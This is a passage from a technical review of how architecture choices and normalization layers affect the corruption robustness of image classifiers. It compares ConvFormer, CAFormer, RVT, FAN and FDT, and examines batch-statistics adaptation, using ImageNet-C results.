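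| Size | Clean accuracy at 224, ConvFormer / CAFormer (%) | mCE at 224, ConvFormer / CAFormer | mCE at 384, ConvFormer / CAFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| S18 | 83.0 / 83.6 | 51.7 / 47.4 | 51.0 / 46.1 |
| S36 | 84.1 / 84.5 | 47.1 / 44.7 | 47.7 / 42.7 |
| M36 | 84.5 / 85.2 | 46.5 / 42.6 | 48.4 / 41.7 |
| B36 | 84.8 / 85.5 | 46.3 / 42.6 | 48.1 / 42.8 |

At 224 pixels, attention lowers mCE by 2.4 to 4.3, or about 2.8 points of plain average error. The gain appears at every size and is still 2.5 to 3.2 after pretraining on ImageNet-21K. This is the best evidence among these studies that attention itself lowers corruption error.

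However, CAFormer is also more accurate on clean images. ConvFormer-M36 and CAFormer-S36 both reach 84.5% clean accuracy, and their mCE differs by only 1.8, or about 1.4 points of unnormalized corruption error. At this image size, roughly half of CAFormer's advantage is associated with its higher clean accuracy. The rest is much smaller than the five-point improvement from a P16 stem in Wang and colleagues' ResNets.

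Training also differed slightly. Yu and colleagues trained ConvFormer with AdamW and CAFormer with LAMB, an optimizer designed for large batches, because CAFormer lost some accuracy with AdamW at their batch size. They also used different dropout settings for the two models. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, changing the optimizer alone moved ResNet-50's corruption error by 2.4 points, so the choice of optimizer could account for a remainder of this size. The gap is consistent across four sizes, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but a consistent effect of the training recipe could.

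The case for attention is stronger at 384 pixels, where ConvFormer-B36 and CAFormer-S36 both have 85.7% clean accuracy but CAFormer's mCE is 5.4 lower. Going from 224 to 384 pixels improves CAFormer's mCE in three of the four model sizes and worsens ConvFormer's in three. One possible reason is that a 7×7 kernel in the third stage spans half the width of the grid at 224 pixels but only 29% at 384, while attention always covers the whole grid. Evaluating ConvFormer with larger kernels at 384 pixels would test this explanation.

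The same table in the follow-up paper lists a Robust-ResNet with an mCE of 34.9, far below CAFormer-M36's 42.6. That figure is almost certainly a plain average error from Wang and colleagues, placed in a column of mCE values. Dividing it by 0.789 gives an mCE of about 44, between CAFormer-M36 and ConvFormer-M36. The Robust-ResNet reaches this mCE without attention and with a clean accuracy of only 81.6%, about three points below those two models.

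## Transformers redesigned for lower corruption error

Several groups have tried to make transformers more robust by keeping self-attention and redesigning the parts around it. Most of their changes also raise clean accuracy.

The three sizes of DeiT give a baseline for separating that gain from effective robustness. Between DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S, mCE falls by about 2.1 for each point of clean accuracy, the same rate used for the convolutional stems. Between DeiT-S and DeiT-B, which Mao and colleagues list with 82.0% clean accuracy and an mCE of 48.5, it falls by about 2.9. A redesigned transformer has effective robustness relative to DeiT only if its mCE is lower than these rates predict for its clean accuracy. Each rate is based on two networks, so differences of a point or less mean little.

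### Components tested for the Robust Vision Transformer

Mao and colleagues changed DeiT-Ti one part at a time, including the convolutional stem, to find components for their Robust Vision Transformer (RVT). They chose components mainly by accuracy under FGSM, a one-step adversarial attack. The table compares the change in mCE with the change the DeiT line predicts from clean accuracy alone.

| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | mCE | Predicted change in mCE | Actual change in mCE |
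|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 22.3 | 71.1 | | |
| No position embedding | 68.3 | 15.8 | 82.4 | +8.4 | +11.3 |
| Last two blocks on a 7×7 grid | 74.8 | 24.3 | 66.9 | −5.6 | −4.2 |
| The same, and first two blocks on a 28×28 grid | 76.4 | 22.3 | 71.5 | −9.0 | +0.4 |
| 8 attention heads instead of 3 | 73.9 | 25.2 | 67.7 | −3.6 | −3.4 |
| Attention only within local windows | 69.1 | 21.0 | 76.9 | +6.6 | +5.8 |
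| Depthwise convolution in the MLP | 73.9 | 31.9 | 65.0 | −3.6 | −6.1 |
| Average pooling instead of class token | 72.4 | 28.4 | 70.0 | −0.4 | −1.1 |

A position embedding gives the network each patch's location in the image. Removing it raises mCE by 11.3 and cuts accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 20.3% to 12.0%. The type of embedding hardly matters, since the four types tested have mCEs of 71.1 to 72.5.

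Attention heads are separate attention computations that run in parallel, each on its own share of the channels. Increasing the number of heads from one to eight lowers mean corruption error (mCE) from 79.5 to 67.7, but twelve heads do slightly worse than eight. Most of the improvement from DeiT-Ti's usual three heads to eight accompanies a rise in clean accuracy.

Only the depthwise convolution in the MLP does clearly better than predicted, by about 2.5. An ordinary MLP processes each patch separately, but the added convolution lets it also use neighbouring patches, while self-attention still covers the whole image. Mao and colleagues think this exchange between neighbours makes the network more robust.

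FGSM accuracy was a poor predictor of corruption error. ViT classifies an image from the output of one extra position, the class token. Replacing the class token with an average over all patches raises FGSM accuracy by 6.1 points but lowers mCE by only 1.1. Adding two early blocks on a 28×28 grid leaves FGSM accuracy at DeiT-Ti's level and raises clean accuracy, but it cancels the entire mCE reduction from the late 7×7 blocks.

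### RVT and its added augmentation

RVT combines the convolutional stem, the 7×7 stage at the end, a suitable number of heads, the convolution in the MLP and average pooling. RVT\* adds a new form of attention scaling and a new augmentation. Apart from that augmentation, all the networks in the table use DeiT's training settings.

| Size | DeiT mCE | RVT clean accuracy (%) | RVT mCE | mCE predicted for RVT from the DeiT line | RVT\* mCE |
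|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ti | 71.1 | 78.4 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 57.0 |
| S | 54.6 | 81.7 | 50.1 | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| B | 48.5 | 82.5 | 47.3 | 47.0 | 46.8 |

RVT lowers mCE relative to DeiT by 12.9 at the smallest size, 4.5 at the middle size and 1.2 at the largest. But its mCE is always within 0.7 of what the DeiT line predicts, so the redesign seems to add no effective robustness. It does reduce the model size or computation needed to reach a given mCE. RVT-S comes within 1.6 of DeiT-B's mCE with about a quarter of the weights. RVT-Ti needs the same amount of computation as DeiT-Ti, though it has 8.6 million weights against 5.7 million.

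The new attention scaling, called position-aware attention scaling, changes the step in which self-attention divides every score by the same constant. It multiplies each score by a learned weight for that pair of positions:

$$\text{output}=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(QK^\top\odot\frac{W_p}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

Here the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication, and $W_p$ contains the learned weights. A small weight reduces one position's influence on another in every image. Mao and colleagues expect this to suppress the spurious connections that appear in a corrupted image.

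Patch-wise augmentation crops, flips or adds weak Gaussian noise to individual patches. In tests on RVT-Ti, it raised FGSM accuracy from about 35% to between 41% and 42%, while attention scaling added only 0.2 to 0.6 points over an ordinary position embedding. Mao and colleagues tested the two only together on ImageNet-C, where they lowered RVT's mCE by 0.5 to 1.2. This small gain can't be credited to the architecture, because Gaussian noise is also one of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

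Liu and colleagues compared ConvNeXt with the augmented versions of RVT, identifiable by their mCEs of 49.4 and 46.8. RVT-B's lead over ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-C-bar may therefore come partly from patch-wise augmentation.

### Visual grouping in fully attentional networks

*Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) investigates why self-attention might protect against corruption. Earlier work had found that a ViT's patch tokens form groups that roughly match the objects in the image. The paper proposes that this grouping filters out noise and irrelevant detail.

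They estimated the number of token groups by computing the similarity of every pair of tokens and counting the large eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. When they fed Gaussian noise into ViT-S, both this count and the remaining noise fell through the middle blocks. In ResNet-50, the noise fell less overall, and mainly at the downsampling layers. This correlation doesn't show that grouping removes noise, because repeated averaging over tokens could both shrink the noise and make the tokens more alike.

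They also offered a mathematical argument based on the information bottleneck, the principle that a good representation keeps what helps to predict the clean signal and discards the rest. If the tokens $x_i$ form Gaussian clusters with the same covariance $\Sigma$, one step of the resulting clustering method replaces each cluster centre $\mu_c$ with a weighted sum of tokens. Up to a factor that depends on the cluster, the weight of token $i$ is

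$$a_{ci}=\frac{\exp(2\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(2\,\mu_{c'}^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i)}$$

This resembles the softmax in self-attention, with the centres as keys. But the sum in the denominator runs over clusters, so each token divides its weight among the clusters. In ordinary self-attention the sum runs over tokens, so each output divides its weight among the tokens it draws on. This difference weakens the claim that self-attention carries out this clustering.

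### Channel attention and its measured gain

An ordinary transformer block mixes channels with an MLP whose weights are the same for every image. A fully attentional network (FAN) makes this step depend on the image too. Let $Z$ be the tokens after self-attention, with a row for each of $d$ channels and a column for each of $n$ tokens. The basic version of channel attention is

$$\text{CA}(Z)=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_QZ)(W_KZ)^\top}{\sqrt n}\right)\text{MLP}(Z)$$

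The softmax produces a $d\times d$ table of weights, which is expensive when there are many channels. The efficient version instead compares each channel with the average $\bar Z$ of all channels:

$$\text{ECA}(Z)=\operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{(W_Q\,s(Z))\,s(\bar Z)^\top}{\sqrt n}\right)\odot\text{MLP}(Z)$$

Here $s$ is a softmax over the tokens. For each channel, the sigmoid gives a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the channel's pattern across the image matches the average pattern. This number scales the channel's output.

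Zhou and colleagues added FAN blocks to three existing networks:

| Original network | Clean accuracy before / after (%) | mCE before / after |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.9 / 81.3 | 56.2 / 51.4 |
| Swin-T | 81.4 / about 81.4 | 59.6 / 54.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 / 82.5 | 54.8 / 53.1 |

The modified Swin-T has a corruption accuracy of 59.4%, which is 73% of its clean accuracy after rounding, so its clean accuracy is between 80.8% and 81.9%.

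From clean accuracy alone, the DeiT line predicts mCE reductions of about 4.1 for ViT-S and 1.2 for ConvNeXt-T, and the actual reductions are 4.8 and 1.7. Swin-T's mCE falls by 5.1 with little or no gain in clean accuracy. Swin computes self-attention only within small windows, while channel attention uses a summary of the whole grid, so FAN blocks may restore some of the global context that Swin lacks. Mao and colleagues likewise found that restricting DeiT-Ti's attention to windows raised its mCE, though its clean accuracy also fell.

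The type of channel attention also affected the mCE of ViT-S, which was 51.4 with the basic version, 50.0 with squeeze-and-excitation (an older method that scales each channel according to its average), and 47.7 with the efficient version. The efficient version also raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points over squeeze-and-excitation. That gain alone predicts a 3.8-point drop in mCE, more than the actual drop of 2.3.

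Other additions may explain part of the drop in mCE from 56.2 to 47.7. For comparisons with competing networks, Zhou and colleagues added a depthwise convolution to the MLP and a learned multiplier to each residual branch. Their ImageNet models also have two extra blocks at the end that apply attention to the class token. The version with an mCE of 47.7 has the same scores as the network in those comparisons, so it probably includes these parts. The depthwise convolution alone lowered DeiT-Ti's mCE by 6.1 in the RVT experiments. The full drop can't be attributed to channel attention, particularly since FAN-S has 28 million weights, compared with 22 million for ViT-S.

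### The data behind 87.1% accuracy and 35.8 mCE

The abstract reports 87.1% clean accuracy and an mCE of 35.8 with 76.8 million weights. These figures come from two versions of FAN-L-Hybrid, both pretrained on ImageNet-22K. The network has ConvNeXt blocks in its early stages and FAN blocks after them.

| Network | Training data and image size | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAN-L-Hybrid | ImageNet, 224 | 84.3 | 43.0 |
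| FAN-L-Hybrid | ImageNet-22K, 224 | 86.5 | 35.8 |
| FAN-L-Hybrid | ImageNet-22K, 384 | 87.1 | 36.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet, 224 | 83.8 | 46.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-22K, 384 | 86.8 | 43.1 |

Pretraining lowers FAN's mCE by 7.2, so the headline figure overstates the benefit of the design alone. FAN has fewer weights than ConvNeXt-B, yet its mCE is still 3.8 lower with ImageNet alone and 7.1 lower with the larger dataset and image size. CAFormer-S36, a simpler mixture of convolution and attention with no channel attention, also does well. Yu and colleagues trained it only on ImageNet, and it reaches 84.5% clean accuracy with an mCE of 44.7, only 1.7 higher than FAN-L-Hybrid's.

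The training recipe also affects the size of FAN's measured lead. Zhou and colleagues report that their small network's mCE is 29.0 points lower than ResNet-50's, but they compare it with the old ResNet-50, which has an mCE of 76.7. They also trained a ResNet-50 with the DeiT recipe, squeeze-and-excitation and strided convolutions for downsampling. Its mCE is 61.6, which cuts the lead to 13.9 points.

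Medewar and Kavitkar (2023), in *Is Attentional Channel Processing Design Required?*, independently tested six existing FAN models. The models' clean accuracies were close to the published ones, for example 82.6% for FAN-S-ViT. On a set of 1,000 images, FGSM attacks made FAN-S-ViT misclassify 36.9% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 38.3% for DeiT-S. A gap this small could be due to the choice of images. Medewar and Kavitkar did not test on ImageNet-C, so their results do not measure FAN's mCE.

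### Attention concentrated on a few tokens

Self-attention can also fail under corruption because it relies on too few patches. In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) plotted a FAN's attention weights in a grid, with a row for each output token and a column for each input token. A few columns stood out, showing that nearly all outputs relied on the same few inputs. When they added Gaussian noise to the image, the attention shifted to entirely different tokens. They call this problem token overfocusing.

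They proposed two remedies. One, token-aware average pooling (TAP), changes the architecture. Before self-attention, a small predictor sets how much to blend each token with averages of its neighbours at different spacings. A token with little information of its own can then still contribute information from its surroundings.

The attention diversification loss (ADL) leaves the architecture alone and adds a term to the training loss. Let $\hat A_i$ be the attention weights of output $i$, after setting all weights below $2/N$ to zero, where $N$ is the number of tokens. In each layer, the loss is

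$$\mathcal L_{\text{ADL}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat A_i\cdot\bar A}{\|\hat A_i\|\,\|\bar A\|}$$

where $\bar A$ is the average of all the $\hat A_i$. The loss is high when the outputs attend to the same tokens, so training pushes them to attend to different ones.

| Network | Original mCE | With TAP | With ADL | With both | Clean accuracy, original / both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT-B\* | 46.8 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 44.7 | 82.6 / 83.1 |
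| FAN-B-Hybrid | 46.1 | 44.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 | 83.9 / 84.3 |
| DeiT-B | 48.5 | not reported | not reported | 46.6 | 82.0 / 82.4 |
| Swin-B | 54.4 | not reported | not reported | 51.9 | 83.4 / 84.0 |

TAP and ADL together lower mCE by 1.9 to 2.5 in all four networks. TAP alone lowers it by 1.2 to 1.3 and raises clean accuracy by 0.4 points, which almost exactly matches the trade-off on the DeiT line. ADL alone lowers mCE by 1.6 to 1.7 and barely changes clean accuracy, so this training loss gives the clearest gain in effective robustness.

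The size of the gain from ADL is uncertain. The seed variation in Wang and colleagues' networks suggests that a difference between two single runs is unlikely to be chance only if it is at least about 1.6 mCE. Guo and colleagues also chose their cutoff for attention weights using ImageNet-C itself. Cutting off weights below $1/N$, $2/N$, $3/N$ and $5/N$ lowered mCE by 1.0, 1.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and they kept $2/N$. Tuning on a separate set of corruptions would have given a fairer estimate. Their baseline mCE for FAN-B-Hybrid is also higher than the one Zhou and colleagues report, 46.1 compared with 45.2, and this difference is about half as large as the gain from ADL.

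Overfocusing is also a doubtful explanation for why TAP works. Guo and colleagues observed the problem mainly in the middle and deep layers. Adding TAP only to the first 30% of layers lowered mCE by 0.4, and adding it only to the other 70% lowered it by 1.1. The gain per layer is nearly the same, so TAP seems to help almost as much where overfocusing is mild.

Local averaging may be a simpler explanation. In FAN-B-Hybrid, plain 5×5 average pooling before self-attention lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points but also lowered mCE by 0.6. For that loss of accuracy, the DeiT line would predict a rise in mCE of about 3.5. The results for individual corruptions also fit this explanation. With TAP and ADL together, the ratio to AlexNet's error fell by 4.8 to 6.3 points on the three noise corruptions and 6.5 on pixelation, but by less than one point on defocus and zoom blur. The noise corruptions account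 for about 40% of the total reduction, although they make up a fifth of the test set.

### Foveated token selection on ImageNet-100

The human eye sees fine detail only at the centre of its gaze and moves to inspect different parts of a scene. The Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT), from *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026), is loosely modelled on this. In each block, two successive depthwise separable convolutions produce features that cover increasingly wide areas of the image. The queries, keys and values each take a third of their channels from the original tokens and a third from each convolution's output.

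A small linear layer then selects the tokens that the block processes. The others pass unchanged to the next block, where the network can select them. An additional loss pushes the share of selected tokens towards a chosen target.

Akkaya and colleagues trained FDT and DeiT with the same settings on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 1,300 training images per class. They tested on the corresponding part of ImageNet-C and reported plain accuracy over the 15 corruptions. The table gives averages over three seeds for networks of DeiT-S size.

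| Network | Token budget | Operations (billions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | all tokens | 4.60 | 80.9 | 56.0 | 26.3 |
| FDT | 20% | 2.09 | 75.4 | 48.2 | 45.9 |
| FDT | 50% | 3.01 | 81.9 | 57.8 | 33.3 |
| FDT | 100% | 4.63 | 84.5 | 62.9 | 32.5 |

FDT becomes less accurate on corrupted images when it selects fewer tokens. It gains 6.9 points over DeiT-S when it keeps every token, but loses 5.1 of those points when the budget falls to 50%. The gain must come from the convolutions that build the queries, keys and values, which again let patches share information with their neighbours. Token selection reduces computation by about a third at the 50% budget. It also raises accuracy under attack, most at the 20% budget, where accuracy on corrupted images is lowest.

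With all tokens, about half of FDT's 6.9-point gain in corrupted accuracy is effective robustness. Between DeiT-Ti and DeiT-S on this dataset, corrupted accuracy rises 0.92 points for each point of clean accuracy, so FDT's extra 3.6 points of clean accuracy would account for 3.3 points of the gain. The 50% version gains 1.8 points over DeiT-S, of which 0.9 is effective robustness. It is less accurate than DeiT-S under the most severe defocus blur (20.9% against 25.9%) and contrast change (14.6% against 19.5%), but more accurate under the most severe JPEG compression (47.1% against 39.1%).

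The benefit shrinks in larger networks. At the 50% budget, FDT beats DeiT on corrupted images by 2.7 points at the Tiny size and by 0.3 points at the Base size, where the standard deviations between seeds are 0.3 to 0.5. ImageNet-100 has about a tenth of ImageNet's training images. Transformers generally need a lot of data to learn that neighbouring patches are related, so built-in convolutions may help less on the full dataset.

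## Experiments on batch, layer and group normalization

Transformers such as DeiT use layer normalization where ResNets use batch normalization, and this difference could explain part of their lower corruption error. Researchers have tested this by replacing the statistics that batch normalization stores in a trained network, or by training the same network again with a different normalization or none.

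### Four formulas

Let $x_{nchw}$ be the activation of image $n$ in channel $c$ at row $h$ and column $w$. All four common normalization layers compute

$$y_{nchw}=\gamma_c\,\frac{x_{nchw}-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_c$$

where $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ are a learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layers differ in which activations they average to get the mean $\mu$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the same activations. In the table, a batch has $N$ images, the grid has $H\times W$ positions, and there are $C$ channels, or $K$ in each group $g$.

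| Layer | Mean $\mu$ | Source of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Batch (BN) | $\frac{1}{NHW}\sum_{n,h,w}x_{nchw}$ | frozen: a running average from training |
| Instance (IN) | $\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}x_{nchw}$ | the test image, one channel at a time |
| Group (GN) | $\frac{1}{KHW}\sum_{c\in g}\sum_{h,w}x_{nchw}$ | the test image, one group of channels at a time |
| Layer (LN), as in ViT and ConvNeXt | $\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}x_{nchw}$ | the test image, one position at a time |

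The original form of LN also averages over positions, which makes it the same as GN with a single group. The learned $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ in all four layers stay fixed after training.

### How a corruption leads BN to mis-scale a channel

Suppose BN has stored a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 for a channel, with $\gamma_c=1$ and $\beta_c=0$. On a clean image, four positions in this channel have the values 2, 2, 6 and 6. BN turns them into −1, −1, 1 and 1, and a ReLU then sets the two negative values to 0.

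A fog-like corruption now halves the spread of the values and raises their level, giving 6, 6, 8 and 8. Their mean is 7 and their standard deviation is 1, but BN still subtracts 4 and divides by 2, which gives 1, 1, 2 and 2. The ReLU therefore passes on all four values, and the next layer receives a signal at two positions where the feature is absent. With the correct statistics, the output would again be −1, −1, 1 and 1.

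IN makes this correction for every image. With GN, the correction depends on the other channels in the group. Suppose a second channel holds 6, 6, 2 and 2. If the corruption leaves it unchanged, the group has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, and the first channel becomes 0.2, 0.2, 1.1 and 1.1, so the shift is only partly corrected. If the corruption changes both channels in the same way, GN removes the shift completely.

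Noise is harder to undo because new statistics can correct a channel's scale but can't restore information that the noise has hidden. For example, independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 raises the channel's standard deviation from 2 to about 2.8. Dividing by 2.8 brings the values back into the usual range, but it also shrinks the normalized signal from ±1 to about ±0.7.

### Replacing the stored statistics

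Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed BN's statistics on corrupted test images without labels and left every weight unchanged. When they had few images, they mixed the new mean $\mu_t$ with the stored mean $\mu_s$:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{M}{M+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{M+n}\,\mu_t$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images, and $M$ is the weight of the stored mean, expressed as a number of images. They mixed the variances in the same way.

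Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, took 32 random images from each corruption and severity and used their statistics alone. Both groups tested the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C:

| Study | Images per estimate | Accuracy before / after (%) | mCE before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | 8, mixed with stored statistics | 39.2 / 48.6 | 76.7 / 65.0 |
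| Benz and colleagues | 32 | 39.2 / 48.7 | 76.7 / 64.9 |
| Schneider and colleagues | 50,000 | 39.2 / 50.7 | 76.7 / 62.2 |

The gain of 11.5 points with all 50,000 images is very large for a change that involves no training. The adapted network's corruption error of 49.3% is slightly lower than the 51.2% that Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe and no adaptation. But the adapted network learns about each corruption from many test images, while the usual benchmark gives a network one image at a time, so the two numbers do not measure the same ability.

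Combining the stored batch normalization statistics with those of a single test image, given a small weight, lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4. Without the stored statistics, Schneider and colleagues needed about eight images just to match the original network, and the gains levelled off after 16 to 32 images. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) reached an mCE of 60.3 with their own ResNet-50 and found little further gain beyond 100 images. They also computed the statistics from the first batch of each corruption and reused them for all later batches, which worked almost as well. The statistics therefore need to suit the corruption, but they can come from images other than the ones being classified.

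The gain is similar across architectures that use BN. Schneider and colleagues tested 25 networks from a standard library, and all of them improved, often by about 10 points of mCE.

Benz and colleagues found that on ImageNet-C the mean and the variance have to be replaced together. Replacing only the mean lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 37.2%, and replacing only the variance lowered it to 34.2%. The worked example shows how this can happen, since dividing by the new standard deviation while still subtracting the old mean gives 2, 2, 4 and 4, which are further from the clean values than the uncorrected output.

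The early layers seem to matter most. On CIFAR-10-C, using new normalization statistics in only the first third of a ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 74.0% to 83.7%, slightly more than using them in every layer (83.1%). Using them in only the last third raised it to just 74.5%.

Activations can also change in ways that a new mean and variance don't correct. In *Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Fuchs, Knoll and Pernkopf (2021) sorted all the activations in a layer and moved them towards the sorted values typical of training images, which also changes the shape of their distribution. On ImageNet-C this lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 by only 1.0 with BN and 1.1 with GN, and it raised the time per image from 0.1 to 12 milliseconds.

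### Batches that make replacement fail

Test images rarely arrive as large batches with the same corruption. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, describe three situations in which new BN statistics become misleading:

- A small batch gives poor estimates of the mean and variance.
- A batch with several corruptions gives an average that fits none of them.
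- A batch dominated by a few classes shifts the statistics towards those classes. If a channel responds to fur and nearly all the images show dogs, BN subtracts much of the evidence for fur.

When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, new batch statistics barely changed ResNet-50's error, from 61.1% to 60.9%. Networks that need no batch statistics had lower error, at 57.3% with group normalization and 56.8% without any normalization. Nado and colleagues reported that new statistics still helped with up to 19 corruptions at once. But their main comparison measured calibration, which can improve when accuracy does not, so the two results need not conflict.

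Normalization statistics computed from a different corruption can give higher error than the stored ones. *Counterbalancing Teacher* tested this on CIFAR-10-C with a network that took its statistics from 32 images with impulse noise. Its error under impulse noise fell from 49.3% to 39.5%, but its error under defocus blur rose from 29.5% to 57.0%. The average error rose from 37.5% to 49.9%, and the clean error rose from 14.2% to 29.0%.

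Replacing the stored batch-normalization statistics with ones computed from test images also brings little or no benefit where the stored statistics already fit. On ImageNet-V2, whose photographs resemble the original test images, replacement lowered the accuracy of Nado and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 62.0% to 58.3%. In Benz and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10-C, a small ResNet gained 28.9 points under medium Gaussian noise but lost 7.8 under changed brightness, where it was already within about a point of a network trained on brightened images before replacement.

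Pretraining on a huge dataset can also remove the benefit of new statistics. For a large ResNeXt (a relative of ResNet) trained only on ImageNet, new statistics lowered mCE from 66.6 to 56.7. When the same network was pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, they barely changed its mCE (51.7 to 51.6), and they raised the mCE of a larger version from 45.7 to 47.3. The Instagram images probably include many blurred, dark and compressed pictures, so the stored statistics already cover them.

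Niu and colleagues compared adaptation in a ResNet-50 with BN, a ResNet-50 with GN and a ViT-B with LN, using Tent, which also adjusts the learned scales and shifts to make the network's predictions more confident. With BN, adaptation deteriorated sharply at batch sizes below eight. The GN and LN networks were much more stable at these sizes, and were also more stable with mixed corruptions and skewed classes. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports the same pattern.

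Under the most severe Gaussian noise, however, the GN network gradually began to assign every image to the same class. A few images with very large gradients seem to trigger this collapse. Niu and colleagues reduced it by leaving out images with uncertain predictions and making the remaining updates less sensitive to small changes in the weights. These experiments tested the stability of adaptation, so they do not show that LN or GN lowers corruption error in a network that doesn't adapt.

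### ResNets trained with another normalization

Three groups replaced BN in ResNets, trained the networks, and tested them on ImageNet-C without adaptation. Besides GN and IN, they tried Fixup, an initialization that makes a ResNet trainable without normalization, and filter response normalization (FRN), which rescales each channel using a single image. The accuracies are averages over the 15 standard corruptions. Those for Fuchs and colleagues are calculated from their figures for each corruption.

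| Study | Network | Measure | BN | GN | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benz and colleagues | ResNet-18 | accuracy (%) | 33.7 | 35.1 | IN: 30.0 |
| Benz and colleagues | ResNet-50 | accuracy (%) | 40.2 | 43.6 | IN: 34.4 |
| Fuchs and colleagues | ResNet-50 | accuracy (%) | 42.8 | 46.3 | FRN: 42.3 |
| Schneider and colleagues | ResNet-50 | mCE | 76.7 | 72.4 | Fixup: 72.0 |
| Schneider and colleagues | ResNet-101 | mCE | 69.0 | 67.6 | Fixup: 68.2 |
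| Schneider and colleagues | ResNet-152 | mCE | 69.3 | 65.4 | Fixup: 67.6 |

GN beats BN in every row. For ResNet-50 the gain is 3.4 points of accuracy in the first two studies and 4.3 points of mCE in the third, which also corresponds to about 3.4 points of accuracy. The agreement is this close partly by luck, since Benz and colleagues list 39.2% accuracy for the standard ResNet-50 with BN elsewhere in their paper, which would make their gain 4.4 points. Still, three separate groups found that GN helps, and few of the effects in the studies of stems, kernels and layer counts have that much support.

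The gain varied across corruptions. In Fuchs and colleagues' networks, GN raised accuracy under changed contrast from 40.4% to 56.9%, which accounts for about a third of the average gain. Accuracy improved by about 6 points each for motion blur and snow, and by 4 to 6 points for the three noise corruptions. It fell slightly for defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression. The large gain on contrast fits the worked example, because lower contrast shrinks the activations of many channels together, and GN can rescale them with the image's own statistics.

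The Fixup network's mCE is 4.7 lower than that of the ResNet-50 with BN, although its clean error is slightly higher (24.2% against 23.9%), so better clean accuracy doesn't explain the gain. None of these networks comes close to a BN network with replaced statistics, which has an mCE of 62.2 for ResNet-50 and 58.0 for ResNet-152. Schneider and colleagues conclude that BN itself is not the reason for the high corruption error. They think the other networks also suffer from shifted activations, but the shift is harder to correct because no stored statistics expose it.

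IN gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet-C but the highest on CIFAR-10-C, where Benz and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 74.0% with BN, 82.4% with GN and 83.2% with IN. One possible reason is that IN removes the average strength of each channel in each image, which the network may need to tell ImageNet's 1,000 classes apart but not CIFAR-10's ten. IN may also have lowered accuracy on ImageNet in general, for clean and corrupted images alike.

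GN's advantage on small images holds across repeated runs. Fuchs and colleagues trained ten ResNet-20 networks with each normalization method. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 77.9% with GN, 75.3% with FRN and 73.0% with BN. On clean images, however, BN was the most accurate at 91.7%, followed by GN at 89.1% and FRN at 87.8%.

### Networks without normalization

*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* reports that batch normalization (BN) can greatly reduce accuracy on noisy images. BN lowered the accuracy of VGG13, a 13-layer network, from 64.5% to 43.6% on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. Averaged over all 19 corruptions, BN raised the error by only 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points in the three architectures. In the Wide ResNet, BN improved accuracy by 4.9 points under changed contrast and by 2.8 points under snow.

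The penalty under noise does not appear consistently on ImageNet. The same paper tested published VGG networks with and without BN on images with Gaussian noise and measured how often the right class was among the top five predictions. BN raised this top-five accuracy by 4.7 points for VGG-16 and 3.9 for VGG-19, and changed it by less than one point for the two smaller networks.

*Counterbalancing Teacher* claims more broadly that networks with no normalization are more robust than networks with BN, LN or IN. It bases this on a CIFAR-10-C comparison in which the network without normalization had the lowest corruption error. The training used neither data augmentation nor dropout (which randomly switches off activations). This isolates the effect of normalization but differs greatly from how people train modern networks.

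The paper also offers a theoretical reason. In linear regression with more weights than training examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent tends to find the smallest. If $X$ holds the training inputs and $Y$ the targets, training without normalization picks the weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad X\theta=Y$$

If training first divides each feature by its standard deviation $u_i$, it minimizes $\sum_i u_i^2\theta_i^2$ instead. Weight on a feature that varies little then adds almost nothing to this sum.

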